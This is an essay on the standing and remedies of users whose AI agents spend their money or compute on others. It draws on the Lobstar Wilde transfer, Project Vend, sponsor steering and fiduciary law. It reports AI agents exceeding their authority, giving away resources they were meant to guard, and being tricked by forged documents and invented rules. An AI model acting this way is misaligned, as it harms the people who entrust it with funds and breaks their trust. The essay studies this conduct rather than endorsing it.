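# Standing and remedies when an AI agent sacrifices its user's interests for others

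## What does it mean for an AI assistant to sacrifice its user's interests for others?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as answer questions. It can search, book, buy, send messages and move money while its user does something else. People now connect agents to payment cards, accounts and crypto wallets. A Google payments protocol records what each party to an agent's purchase saw, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that this doesn't help a user whose agent bought something without approval.

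An assistant with that kind of access could use some of its user's resources to benefit other people. It might do this by mistake or because a swindler persuaded it to. It might also do it on purpose, because its training left it with a tendency to count everyone's interests equally, and a child at risk of malaria needs 1,000 dollars more than most users of AI assistants do. The user then faces questions familiar from the law of trusts about whether they have a complaint, against whom, and what they can get back.

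Suppose a user has linked a bank account and a card to an assistant and pays a subscription for a fixed amount of computing each month. The user asks the assistant to pay some bills. It pays them, then sends 1,000 dollars from the same account to a malaria charity (the "unauthorised gift"). Nothing the user said covers donations, so the assistant has exceeded its authority, and the bank statement will show the donation.

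Later the user needs a hotel and leaves the choice to the assistant. Two hotels would suit the user equally well, and the assistant books the one that costs $120 more because it pays its staff better. The user sees only an ordinary hotel bill. In this tilted choice, the assistant was allowed to pick either hotel, but it misused that discretion by exercising it for someone else's benefit.

The diverted effort involves no payment. Between the user's own jobs, the assistant spends 60 dollars' worth of the user's paid usage on public health research. The user may notice that the month's allowance ran out early, or may notice nothing. The loss is also hard to price. If the allowance would have lapsed unused, it's unclear that the user lost anything, but if an urgent job stalled because the allowance had run out, the user lost more than 60 dollars.

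In each case the assistant acts on impartial grounds, giving everyone's interests equal weight regardless of who owns the resources. It also acts without asking the user. An assistant that proposed the donation and got the user's approval would be doing its job.

### Error, fraud, self-dealing and refusal

Most of the ways agents cost their users money have nothing to do with impartiality. In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs that his agent had ordered. Eggs were not on his shopping list, and the agent could not explain the purchase (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*). *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) uses the term "errant tool problem" for agents that exceed their users' wishes. Read literally, the term also covers the unauthorised gift. But the agent would not have ordered the eggs if it had read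 the shopping list accurately, whereas the assistant that makes the gift already has the right account, balance and owner, so correcting its facts would not stop it.

Fraud by outsiders should also be treated as a separate category. Companies already sell agents that phone businesses, negotiate bills and book tables for their users. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) warns that the person at the other end can pressure or flatter the agent, or invent an emergency, to get concessions the user never authorised. An agent that pays out on a false story has been deceived, and the liar is the obvious person to blame. The categories overlap, though, because an agent disposed to help strangers is a good target for false stories of hardship.

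Self-dealing is harder to tell apart from the tilted choice. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for under 500 dollars. The agent finds it at 425 and at 450, and buys at 450 because its provider (the company that develops the assistant or offers it to users) has a deal with that seller. The receipt looks just like the one for the more expensive hotel. The cases differ only in the agent's reason and in who benefits, which is the provider here and the hotel's staff in the tilted choice.

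There is already experimental evidence that AI can steer people's purchases towards sponsors. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a persuasive chatbot got many more of them to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. When offered a dollar in place of the book, people who had used the chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep the book, so it is unclear how much the steering harmed them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a thirty-token instruction from the user removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models tested, except for harmful products, which remained a concern.

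Open refusal is the easiest case to rule out as a sacrifice of the user's interests. An assistant that tells its user it won't book a bullfight may annoy them and waste their time, but the user keeps their money and can book elsewhere. In all three running cases, the assistant isn't open with its user in this way.

### Fiduciaries, standing and remedies

In law, a fiduciary is someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person, the beneficiary. Trustees and lawyers are fiduciaries. So are agents in the legal sense, who agree to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The "agent" in "AI agent" comes from computer science and does not carry this legal meaning. Riedl and Desai note that software does not agree to anything in the way a human agent does, and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) states that fiduciary duty does not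 currently extend to conversational AI.

The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to act for the beneficiary rather than for itself or third parties. It saves the principal from having to list everything the agent must not do. The law of trusts and agency determines how strict the duty is and whether a kind motive relaxes it.

An example from Riedl and Desai helps to show how loyalty differs from authority. A principal gives an agent up to 100 dollars to get a document delivered by ten the next morning. A private courier charges 95 dollars and the post office 75. The agent may reasonably choose the courier, given recent trouble with the mail. Spending 150 dollars would exceed the agent's authority, as the unauthorised gift does. The tilted choice looks more like hiring the courier, since the agent picks a more expensive option within its permission. But the user gets nothing for the extra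 120 dollars spent on the hotel, whereas the principal gets a better chance of on-time delivery for the extra 20 dollars spent on the courier.

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Courts generally grant it only to people with a personal stake in the dispute, so a neighbour who disapproves of the malaria donation has no standing to sue over it.

Moral standing to complain belongs to the person the wrongdoer owed a duty to, and it entitles that person to demand redress. If the assistant or its provider owed the user loyalty, only the user can say "you owed me better than that", though anyone may think the assistant behaved badly. Moral standing doesn't guarantee a legal case, and a person with no serious moral grievance can still have a legal case that rests on a technicality.

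A remedy is something a court orders, or a wrongdoer offers, to correct a wrong, such as repayment. Standing doesn't guarantee a remedy. In the case of diverted effort, the user might get a hearing but fail to show a quantifiable loss.

### Lobstar Wilde

The closest real incident took place in February 2026. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde as an experiment. He gave it a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana (SOL), an account on X, and instructions to turn the money into a million dollars and make no mistakes. Strangers soon created a joke currency named after the agent and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet. Two days after the launch, a user calling himself "treasure David" wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, roughly $300, for treatment. The agent sent him every LOBSTAR token it held, about 52 million.

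Estimates of the tokens' value vary by source and date. ForkLog (2026) put it at about 250,000 dollars, and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* at 441,000. As the story spread and the price rose, the tokens reached almost 550,000 dollars on paper. The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes but got only around 40,000 dollars, because the market was too thin to absorb them.

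Pash wrote that the agent's session had crashed and that the restart wiped its working memory, including the fact that it already held a large stock of tokens. By his account, the agent then bought a small amount to give away, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them all. An onlooker on X suspected a decimal error instead: the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and sent 52.439 million. The amounts roughly fit, since a thousand times $300 falls between the two early valuations. But Pash's account explains why the transfer matched the agent's entire holding, which a decimal error would have done only by coincidence.

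On either account the size of the transfer was a mistake, as with the eggs, though the sum was much larger. The small gift the agent meant to make is relevant here because the agent had a single financial goal, yet it set out to give some of the wallet's contents to a stranger who said his uncle needed medical treatment. It had made similar small gifts before. SolanaFloor puts the intended gift at 300 to 320 dollars, while the agent wrote in its own post that it was four dollars, probably confusing it with 4 SOL.

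But even the small gift is a doubtful example of impartial diversion. Pash had said that he cared less about guardrails than about giving the agent desires and autonomy, so he may have accepted its habit of tipping strangers. The tokens were a windfall, not part of his 50,000 dollars. The gifts may also have been good business, because trading in the token paid fees into the wallet, which reportedly held over 300,000 dollars by the end of the weekend. And in the message sent with the transfer, the agent said it would laugh if the uncle died, which does not suggest impartial concern.

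### Project Vend

In a better-documented case, an agent gave away what it was supposed to look after. For about a month in 2025, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, with instructions to make a profit. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, staff talked Claudius into numerous discount codes, and it gave some items away free, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It did openly refuse orders for sensitive items.

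For a second phase, the company installed newer models and added a supervising agent, the "CEO", to impose discipline. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The CEO rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency toward customers, but it approved about eight times as many, or at least 800. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. The shop did begin to make money, possibly despite the CEO's decisions.

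Reporters at the Wall Street Journal then tried Claudius. According to Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, it ended up more than 1,000 dollars in the red after giving away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that somebody had persuaded it to buy for marketing. Much of this resulted from trickery. One journalist cited a made-up company rule to get all prices set to zero, and another produced forged board papers to suspend the CEO's powers.

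The newsroom run was therefore largely a case of fraud by outsiders. In Anthropic's own office, by contrast, customers got many of their discounts just by asking. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful left them making business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". These discounts were disloyal to the shop's owner, but they weren't impartial either. Weighing everybody's interests equally would not have made a free tungsten cube for an employee of an AI company a priority. Claudius favoured the customers it was chatting with over the owner, who wasn't in the chat.

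### Has an assistant ever done this on purpose?

As of early December 2026, no documented case has come to light of a deployed assistant deliberately spending its user's money or paid computing time on strangers because that would do more good. Agents do act against their users' intentions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had collected 44 such incidents in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It grades them for overreach and deception but not for motive, and 25 involved both. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a case of the reverse, in which an OpenAI research model spent a stranger's test tokens, without permission, to finish its task.

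The lack of cases is more reassuring for some kinds of diversion than for others. An unauthorised gift of 1,000 dollars shows up on a bank statement, and somebody would probably have complained by now. But tilted choices and diverted effort could be fairly common without anyone finding out. METR relies mainly on what companies publish and says it can't rule out much worse incidents that nobody reported or caught.

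Simulations give some idea of whether current models tend to sacrifice their users' interests for others. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models drive tractors on a simulated farm, where sparing an animal in the road usually took two units of fuel from a tank of about two hundred. When the instructions said that the crew's morality counted towards its score, five of the six reasoning models ran over fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without that line, all six ran over more than 84%, although about a fifth of the detours took no extra fuel. So without such an instruction, these models would use hardly any of their employer's resources to help a third party. When they spared animals because of the instruction, they were doing as they were told, which is not diversion either.

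*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the tilted choice. It had ten models book outings for users who never mentioned animal welfare. Picking at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model avoided it 64.7% of the time and the worst 19%. Part of that shortfall comes from serving the customer, since the experiment made the harmful outing the closest match to each request. When the same models were told that they worked for an ethical travel company, but not which choice to make, the rate rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, even though the users' requests had not changed. A travel company could therefore produce tilted choices today by giving a model a paragraph about the company's values, and those choices would reflect the company's preference.

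## Is the user wronged if the money did more good elsewhere?

An act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. Somebody who destroys a beautiful landscape for fun has probably done wrong, but there may be nobody they have wronged. *In Defense of Directed Duties* (Jonker, 2017) uses the example of a promise to help Stephanie move house. Someone who makes that promise and doesn't turn up wrongs Stephanie. Philosophers call a duty that one person owes to another a directed duty, and moral standing to complain depends on there being one. An assistant that gives away 1,000 dollars of its user's money may have behaved badly, and the user is certainly poorer, but neither fact settles whether the user has a complaint of their own.

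### A world where nobody can complain

The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined Nowheresville in *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970) to isolate the difference. Its inhabitants are at least as kind as real people, and they have duties. They stop at red lights because the law requires it and give to charity because their consciences require it. But they have no rights against each other. If a driver runs a red light and hits another car, he has disobeyed the law, but the other driver has no grievance. Feinberg even allows promises and contracts in Nowheresville, but people owe the resulting obligations to God or a sovereign. Someone who breaks a contract there therefore wrongs the sovereign rather than the other party.

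Suppose a provider trains its assistant to be careful with users' money because careless assistants are bad for business, or bad for the world. The assistant then follows a rule about the user's money, much as someone who borrows a car might have a duty to look after it that isn't owed to the car. It's a further question whether anyone owes it to the user that the assistant follows the rule.

Feinberg thinks Nowheresville lacks the activity of claiming. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can say the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones or his representative can claim it. Jones can also release Smith from the debt. Jones can have a claim without knowing it, as the user might in the tilted choice.

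Stephen Darwall explains this power through the "second-person standpoint", which people take when they make demands on one another and answer them. In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall (2013) distinguishes two kinds of authority. Any member of the moral community may blame a wrongdoer. The person with the claim has a further authority, to use at their discretion, to permit the act beforehand, and afterwards to demand an apology or compensation, or to forgive. So only the user can forgive the agent for the malaria donation. Darwall compares the two kinds of authority to the law, where victims decide whether to sue but not whether the state prosecutes.

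Darwall follows P. F. Strawson in holding that it makes sense to demand something only of those who could change their conduct because they see that the demand is legitimate. Whether an AI assistant can do that is disputed. The user's complaint is less open to dispute if it is addressed to the provider, which trained the assistant and offered it to the public. Saying that the assistant owes its user something can then be shorthand for saying that the provider does.

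R. Jay Wallace goes further than Darwall and treats all of morality between persons as duties owed to particular people, who hold matching claims. In *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, an interview about his book *The Moral Nexus*, Wallace (2019) uses the example of a promise to read a friend's manuscript over the summer. The friend's claim presumptively rules out not reading it, rather than being just one more reason to weigh. So it's wrong to break the promise even if that would do more good, and even if it would lead other people to break fewer promises.

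Wallace also has an unusual account of the wrong. According to Kumar's (2020) review of *The Moral Nexus*, Wallace locates it in the agent's disregard of the claim, not in what then happens to the person who holds it. If that's right, a user could have a complaint without being any worse off.

### The impartialist case

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, written during the East Bengal refugee crisis of 1971, Peter Singer (1972) starts from the premise that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He adds the principle that if people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. He argues that this duty doesn't depend on distance or on how many other people could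 help but don't. He concludes that people in rich countries ought to give away much of what they spend on things they don't need, and that it is wrong of them not to.

If the user would have spent the 1,000 dollars on a slightly better television, then by Singer's principle they ought to have sent it to the malaria charity, or to something at least as good. The assistant's unauthorised gift therefore brought about what the user should have done anyway, and the user's complaint seems to be that they lost the chance to do wrong.

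Darwall's own theory partly supports the impartialist. He argues that it is incoherent to blame someone for an act while accepting that they had sufficient reason to do it. He also ties directed duties to resentment, a personal form of blame. So if saving a child was sufficient reason for the gift, the user's resentment looks misplaced, and their claim to have been wronged looks doubtful.

Singer's argument, however, is about people giving their own money, and it needs more premises to cover an assistant giving away someone else's. He says in a note that by "obligation" he means only what a person ought to do, which leaves open whether they owe it to anybody and who may complain. He also counts "doing something that is wrong in itself" among the sacrifices that can block the duty to help. If giving away another person's money without permission is wrong in itself, his principle might not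 support the gift. An impartialist will deny that it is, or that it's wrong enough to compare with a child's death. The dispute is then about what the user had a claim to.

### Ownership

*Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism* illustrates the usual conflict between equality and special ties with three people. A has to allocate scarce resources between B, who has a special relationship with A, and C, who is needier. In the case of the unauthorised gift, the money also already belonged to B, the user, and this is the user's simplest complaint.

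The impartialist can reply that property is a human arrangement and must give way to need. Singer quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that people owe whatever they have beyond their needs to the poor by natural right. On that view, the user's money partly belonged to the poor, and the assistant gave it to them.

The people this charity helps had no claim to this particular 1,000 dollars on Feinberg's, Wallace's or Kumar's view. Feinberg observes that a duty of charity requires giving to some of a large number of eligible people, none of whom can claim the contribution as their due. Wallace, as Kumar reports, thinks that people in need do hold claims against the affluent, but that each of them can demand only that an affluent person contribute a fair share to a collective effort. Kumar finds even this implausible, and thinks that failing to give is wrong without wronging the needy. Even if the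 people the charity helps had a claim to the money, it would be up to them or their representatives to press it, and nobody appointed the assistant to represent them. The assistant would also have had to work out the user's fair share and whether the user had already paid it.

Ownership also explains why taking something can wrong its owner even when it does no harm. Someone who cuts across a lawn without permission wrongs the owner even if the grass springs back. The ownership reply gets weaker as the resource gets less like property. In the tilted choice case, the user had authorised spending on a hotel, and in the diverted effort case, the user may have had only a right to some service.

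### The undertaking

The user gave the assistant access to the account so that it could do a job. If a human helper had accepted that job, Wallace's account of promising would apply directly. The user would have a claim against that helper in particular, and the good that the money could do elsewhere wouldn't cancel it. Software may not be able to promise, but a provider that offers its product as the user's own assistant invites people to hand over cards and passwords on that understanding, and the user can hold the provider to it.

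The assistant's undertaking explains what is wrong with the tilted choice much better than ownership does, because the job was to choose a hotel for the user. But how far the undertaking extends depends on what the provider offered. If the sign-up page says plainly that the assistant favours hotels that pay their staff well, a user who accepts those terms can't complain about the 120 dollars.

Impartialists are right that promises give way to emergencies. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should still stop to pull a drowning child out of a pond, and few friends would object. Wallace also calls the constraint presumptive. But the assistant's case is different because it spends the user's money without telling them, while the rescuer ruins their own clothes and apologises to the friend for being late.

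Malaria also differs from the pond because it is there every day. If it released the assistant from its promise to the user once, it would do so again with the next 1,000 dollars. Under Singer's stronger principle, which he thinks is correct, the giving would stop only when giving more would cause the giver or their dependents as much suffering as it relieved. A promise to handle somebody's money isn't worth much if it holds only after most of the money has gone. An impartialist could accept this and conclude that providers shouldn't make such promises. That position is coherent, but providers should then tell users they make no such promise before users link their accounts.

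Not everyone accepts Wallace's view of what obligations do. According to the University of Passau's announcement of a new article, *Neuerscheinung zur deliberativen Signifikanz moralischer Pflichten*, Lukas Naegeli argues that theories based on ordinary reasons can either explain why obligations seem to rule options out or dismiss that appearance as an illusion. If it is an illusion, an undertaking is just a strong reason, which saving a life might outweigh.

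Even then, the user could be owed compensation. A passer-by who breaks a shop window to reach a defibrillator does the right thing, but most people would think that someone other than the shopkeeper should pay for the new window. Similarly, the user might have no reasonable grounds to resent a justified gift but still reasonably expect the provider to refund the 1,000 dollars. Darwall's point about blame doesn't exclude this, because someone can owe money without having done anything blameworthy. The impartialist case is therefore a stronger argument against the user's resentment than for making the user bear the cost.

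### The right to decide, even wrongly

Even if the user ought to have given the money and had no excuse for keeping it, they might still say that the decision was theirs. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended the idea that people can have a right to do wrong, and *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of Pomona College class notes on his article, shows how this could be possible. A person is at liberty to do something if they have no duty not to do it. They have a claim-right if other people have a duty towards them, such as a duty not to interfere. A user might have no moral liberty to keep the money and still have a claim-right that nobody else give it away.

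Under Feinberg's definition, a person has a legal claim-right to something only if they are at liberty with respect to it, with no duty to give it up. If the same holds in morality, a user who ought to give up the 1,000 dollars has no full claim-right to it. But the user can still make the narrower claim that the assistant wronged them by taking the decision about the money away from them, since they may have a duty to give up the money without having a duty to give up that decision.

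The Pomona notes suggest a reason to protect even a decision that someone is about to get wrong: making the right choice loses some of its value if the wrong one isn't possible. If an agent donates a user's money without asking, the user hasn't been generous. *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* disputes the need for a right to do wrong, because people can develop their characters and shape their lives by choosing among permissible options, which differ enough to make the choices matter. The paper says the intuition that such a right exists comes from caution, since wrongly interfering carries a different and presumably worse risk than wrongly holding back.

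Caution would still count against most unauthorised gifts, because the assistant may not know that the rent is due on Friday or that the user already gives away a tenth of their income. But an assistant that can read every account and email may know these things better than a close friend would, and the case for caution weakens as its information improves. If the risk of a mistake is the only objection to interfering, the user has little to complain about when the assistant was right about them.

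Waldron's version gives the user a better complaint, though the value of being free to choose badly seems small compared with a child's life. The complaint is more convincing when combined with the user's ownership of the money and the assistant's undertaking, which explain why the decision was the user's rather than the assistant's.

### Reliance

People who trust an assistant stop checking its work and make plans with money they believe they still have, so the user may miss a rent payment because of the gift. Reliance alone doesn't support a claim, though. A man who sets his watch by his neighbour's evening walk can't complain when she stays at home. The user's reliance supports a claim because the provider invited it, so the argument depends on the provider's undertaking.

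Reliance explains why secrecy makes things worse. A user who knew that the assistant preferred hotels with well-paid staff could have compared the prices themselves. Reliance also gives the impartialist a reason to favour loyalty. If assistants gave away their users' money, people would stop trusting them with it, and the assistants would be less useful to everybody. Loyalty may be the best way to act on impartial concern once people have divided up the work.

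### Goodin's lifeguard

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), the political theorist Robert Goodin developed this thought to explain what states owe their own citizens. His assigned-responsibility model starts by assuming that the only duties are general ones, which are the same for everyone and owed to everyone. One of them is to rescue people from drowning. If only one person is on the beach when a swimmer gets into trouble, the duty falls on that person because nobody else can help.

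If hundreds of people on a beach all swim out to rescue someone, they will get in each other's way, and several may drown. So the community appoints a lifeguard, who then has a special duty to rescue swimmers. The community may have chosen her for good reasons, such as her strong swimming, but her special duty comes from the appointment and not from those reasons. The moral force of that duty comes entirely from the general duty to save people.

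Goodin thinks many special duties work this way. A hospital cares for its patients better if it gives each one a particular doctor than if every doctor divides their time equally among all of them. A defendant does better with one lawyer than with a different one at each hearing. Specialisation helps, nobody can keep track of everyone's case in detail, and some processes, such as an adversarial trial, only work if each person has an advocate.

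This extends easily to AI assistants. An assistant that knows one user's diary, budget and allergies will book a better trip than one that divides its attention among all the world's travellers. The model also makes loyalty fairly robust in ordinary circumstances. The community can replace a lifeguard who is bad at the job, but Goodin says this is a matter for "another level" and another forum. Unless she is clearly and grossly incompetent, bystanders should let her do the job. An assistant that decides midway through a booking that the hotel's staff need its help more than the user does would be reassigning itself.

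### Is the duty owed to the user?

The model can explain why the assistant should be loyal, but it's less clear that it gives the user a complaint when the assistant isn't. Darwall raises this problem about rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow whichever rules would have the best results if generally adopted. Those rules would probably let someone who has been promised something insist on it or release the promiser. But on this view, people should follow the rules because they are useful, so even though the rules treat promises as owed to someone, the duty to follow them isn't owed to anyone in particular. A disloyal assistant would be breaking a good rule about users, and the user would be in much the same position as the injured driver in Nowheresville.

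This criticism doesn't quite fit Goodin, who describes general duties as duties that people have *toward* one another. The drowning swimmer may already have had a claim against everybody on the beach to be rescued. If so, appointing a lifeguard directs that claim at one person. The lifeguard's special duty can then be owed to the swimmer because the general duty was, so a lifeguard who ignores the swimmer would wrong them.

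Everyone has a general duty not to give away other people's money, so an AI assistant that gives away its user's money without authorisation wrongs the user, whether or not anybody has assigned it to them. But nobody has a general claim on humanity for help with booking a hotel, let alone for the cheaper of two equally good ones, so the assistant has no such general duty to inherit. If it is wronging the user when it picks the more expensive hotel to benefit others, the duty it owes them has to come from somewhere else. The obvious source is its undertaking to act for the user.

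Goodin's discussion of contracts supports this. He considers a model in which special relationships create new duties, and gives the example of a lease. He had no duty at all to let a particular man live in a room in his house until the two of them signed one. He later argues that special duties get all their moral force from general ones, but he allows that general duties alone don't always determine who has to do what. A provider's offer and a user's acceptance could settle that. But the more the user's complaint rests on that agreement, the less it has to do with the division of labour.

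In practice a user might not care about the difference, because a useful rule that lets users complain would give them somebody to complain to, and perhaps a refund. But their standing would depend on the rule being useful. If the world would do better with a rule that ignored complaints about small diversions, users would lose their standing without anybody having wronged them.

### People with no protector

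An assistant could also use part of Goodin's model to justify putting others ahead of its user. A system in which everyone champions their own people is impartial only if everyone has a champion. Some people don't, because nobody was ever assigned to them or because their protector can't or won't do the job. Goodin compares them to a hospital patient whom a clerical error has left off every doctor's list, and who therefore becomes the responsibility of all the doctors. Refugees likewise become the responsibility of all states together.

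A child whose government can't provide a mosquito net seems to fit that description. An assistant could reason that the child has no effective protector, that responsibility therefore falls on everyone, and that the assistant itself is well placed to help. Goodin's conclusions would encourage this reasoning, since he thinks the world assigns responsibilities so badly that states are often wrong to put their own citizens first. Singer reaches a similar conclusion in a later postscript. He accepts that it may be better for everyone if people are mainly responsible for their own lives, but calls this a secondary principle that the evil of starvation overrides.

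Goodin's text contains some obstacles to this reasoning. He holds that the responsibility for refugees belongs to states as a group, and that no single state has a duty to take a given refugee, although it does no wrong by agreeing to. He also says that one of people's more important duties in such cases is to organise political action so that the whole community meets its responsibilities, not necessarily to do it all themselves. He adds this to avoid the conclusion that well-off Swedes should send all their food abroad because the welfare state would feed their own children. The equivalent for an assistant would be to suggest that the user donate, since the user shares the responsibility with everyone else. A provider could also announce that its assistants will give a share of each subscription to charity, so that people can take this into account when deciding whether to sign up.

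These obstacles count against quietly diverting the user's money, but they don't give the user absolute priority. Goodin says a state would be wrong to press its own citizens' claims strongly to the disadvantage of people who have no advocate, and he makes the same point about lawyers when the other side has none. An assistant haggling with a cleaner who has no assistant of her own may have to go easier on her than its user would like. This limits how hard the assistant may push for the user, but it doesn't permit the assistant to spend the user's money on her.

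### Where the complaint is weakest

The user's complaint about the unauthorised gift is the strongest of the three. The money was theirs, the assistant's job was to pay bills, and it had no right to give the money away. The impartialist may show that saving a life outweighed all this, but the user could still reasonably ask for the money back. A user who learns of the gift and is glad of it can waive the complaint.

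In the tilted choice, the user's complaint rests almost entirely on the undertaking. Ownership and the right to decide give it little support, since the user handed over the choice. But the assistant was supposed to choose for the user, who never agreed to pay 120 dollars for somebody else's benefit. The user's ignorance doesn't weaken the complaint, since on Feinberg's account people can have a claim without knowing it. Some people, though, would happily pay more to stay somewhere that treats its staff well, and an assistant with good evidence that its user is one of them would serve that user by booking the more expensive hotel.

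A user may have no complaint at all about diverted effort. If the diversion stalled an urgent job, they have an ordinary grievance. But suppose the allowance was about to lapse and the research delayed nothing. The user lost no money, and the assistant overrode none of their decisions. Whether it wronged them then depends on whether the 60 dollars' worth of computing was theirs. If the provider sold them a fixed quantity to use as they pleased, the assistant wronged them as someone wrongs the owner of the lawn, even though it did no damage. If the provider sold them only a right to have their requests answered up to some limit, the idle capacity still belonged to the provider, and the user has no more of a complaint than a diner whose restaurant gives away unsold food after closing.

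## Does a good motive excuse breaking a duty of loyalty?

A good motive generally does not excuse breaking a duty of loyalty, at least in law. A trustee who gives the beneficiary's money to an excellent cause is still in breach, and so is an agent who does the same with a principal's money. But courts developed the duty mainly to deal with selfish fiduciaries, so it is less obvious how it applies to generous ones.

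### What loyalty forbids

Under the no-conflict rule, fiduciaries may not put themselves in a position where their own interest, or a duty to someone else, might conflict with their duty to the beneficiary. Under the no-profit rule, they need permission to keep any gain they make through their position. Both rules apply even to fiduciaries who act honestly. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), a trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries together bought shares in a company in which the trust already had a stake. They reorganised the company and made money for the trust as well as for themselves. The House of Lords accepted that they had acted honestly, but still made them give up their profit, less an allowance for their work, because they had not obtained properly informed consent.

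Neither rule fits the unauthorised gift very well. An assistant that sends 1,000 dollars to a malaria charity makes no profit and has no obvious interest in the charity. But courts also describe loyalty more broadly. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1998), Lord Justice Millett, an English appeal judge, said that a fiduciary may not act for their own benefit or a third person's without the principal's informed consent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US agency law that courts often follow, also bars agents from using a principal's property for a third party's purposes.

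### Sole interest or best interest?

US trust law traditionally requires a trustee to act *solely* in the beneficiary's interest. As Langbein (2005) explains in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, this duty comes with a conclusive presumption called the "no further inquiry" rule. If the trustee had a conflict of interest, the beneficiary can cancel the transaction even if the trustee proves that the price was fair or that the trust benefited.

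Langbein thinks this rule is too strict, because conflicts of interest are common and many do no harm. A dentist who recommends a gold crown will profit from fitting it, but the patient may need one. He argues that the rule made sense two centuries ago, when the courts that supervised trusts were bad at establishing facts and a trustee could easily hide wrongdoing. Civil procedure, record-keeping and disclosure have improved since. The exceptions have also multiplied. Trustees in the United States may charge for their services, and banks may invest trust money in their own mutual funds.

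He would make the presumption rebuttable. A trustee with a conflict would still be presumed to be in breach, but could escape liability by proving that the transaction was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest. The test would be objective, so the trustee's sincere belief that the transaction met this standard wouldn't be enough.

Melanie Leslie replied the same year in the William & Mary Law Review with *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule*. She argues mainly that beneficiaries are badly placed to protect themselves. A shareholder who distrusts a company's managers can sell the shares, but a beneficiary often can't leave the trust and may know little about how the trustee runs it. A strict rule therefore has to provide the deterrence that markets provide elsewhere. A trustee with a good reason for a conflicted deal can already ask the beneficiaries or a court to approve it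 beforehand. Under Langbein's rule, beneficiaries would have to fight over the merits afterwards, against a trustee who holds most of the evidence. Langbein partly addresses this by proposing that a trustee who could prudently have asked a court first should pay the beneficiary's reasonable legal costs.

The best-interest view has gained more acceptance for agents than for trustees. A commentary published by JD Supra cites the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for US states. Under that Act, an agent who acts carefully and competently in the principal's best interest isn't liable merely because the agent also benefits.

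An altruistic assistant gains little from this, because the softer standard still protects only fiduciaries who served their beneficiary well. Neither the malaria donation nor the extra $120 for the hotel benefited the user. The softer standard would matter if the two hotels had cost the same and the assistant had chosen the one that paid its staff better. Even that would be a breach on a strict reading of "solely", but on a best-interest reading it's hard to see what the user could object to.

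Leslie's worry about evidence also applies to AI assistants. An assistant can log every step it takes, which supports Langbein's argument, but a record of the hotel it booked doesn't show why it chose that one.

### Trustees with a cause

*Cowan v Scargill* (1985) is the leading English case on fiduciaries who favour a cause. The mineworkers' pension fund held more than £3 billion and had ten trustees, five appointed by the National Coal Board and five by the National Union of Mineworkers, including the union's president, Arthur Scargill. The union's trustees refused to approve an investment plan unless the fund stopped increasing its overseas investments, sold its existing ones when the time was right, and kept out of energy industries that competed with coal. They wanted to support British industry, particularly coal, and none of them stood to profit personally.

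The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, held that they were in breach of duty. Trustees must act in the best interests of present and future beneficiaries, and where a trust exists to provide money, that normally means their best financial interests. The union's trustees could argue that a healthy coal industry was good for miners, but many of the beneficiaries had retired or were miners' widows, and Megarry thought any benefit to them through the national economy was too speculative and remote. Trustees had to put their own moral and political views aside. He added that they might have to act "dishonourably (though not illegally)", for example by abandoning an agreed but unsigned sale for a better offer.

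Megarry did accept that if every beneficiary was an adult with strict moral views, say against alcohol, a little more money from brewery shares might not benefit them at all. In 2014 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, went further. It concluded that pension trustees may act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think the members share it and there's no risk of significant financial detriment. An assistant with good evidence that its user cares about hotel workers could meet the first condition, but $120 would be a significant detriment on most hotel bills.

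American law is stricter. In *Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience*, Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff (2020) distinguish two kinds of investing based on environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors, which could produce identical portfolios. In "risk-return" ESG, a trustee might avoid an oil company because the market has underestimated the risk of lawsuits and regulation. In "collateral benefits" ESG, the trustee might avoid the same company to benefit other people by reducing pollution.

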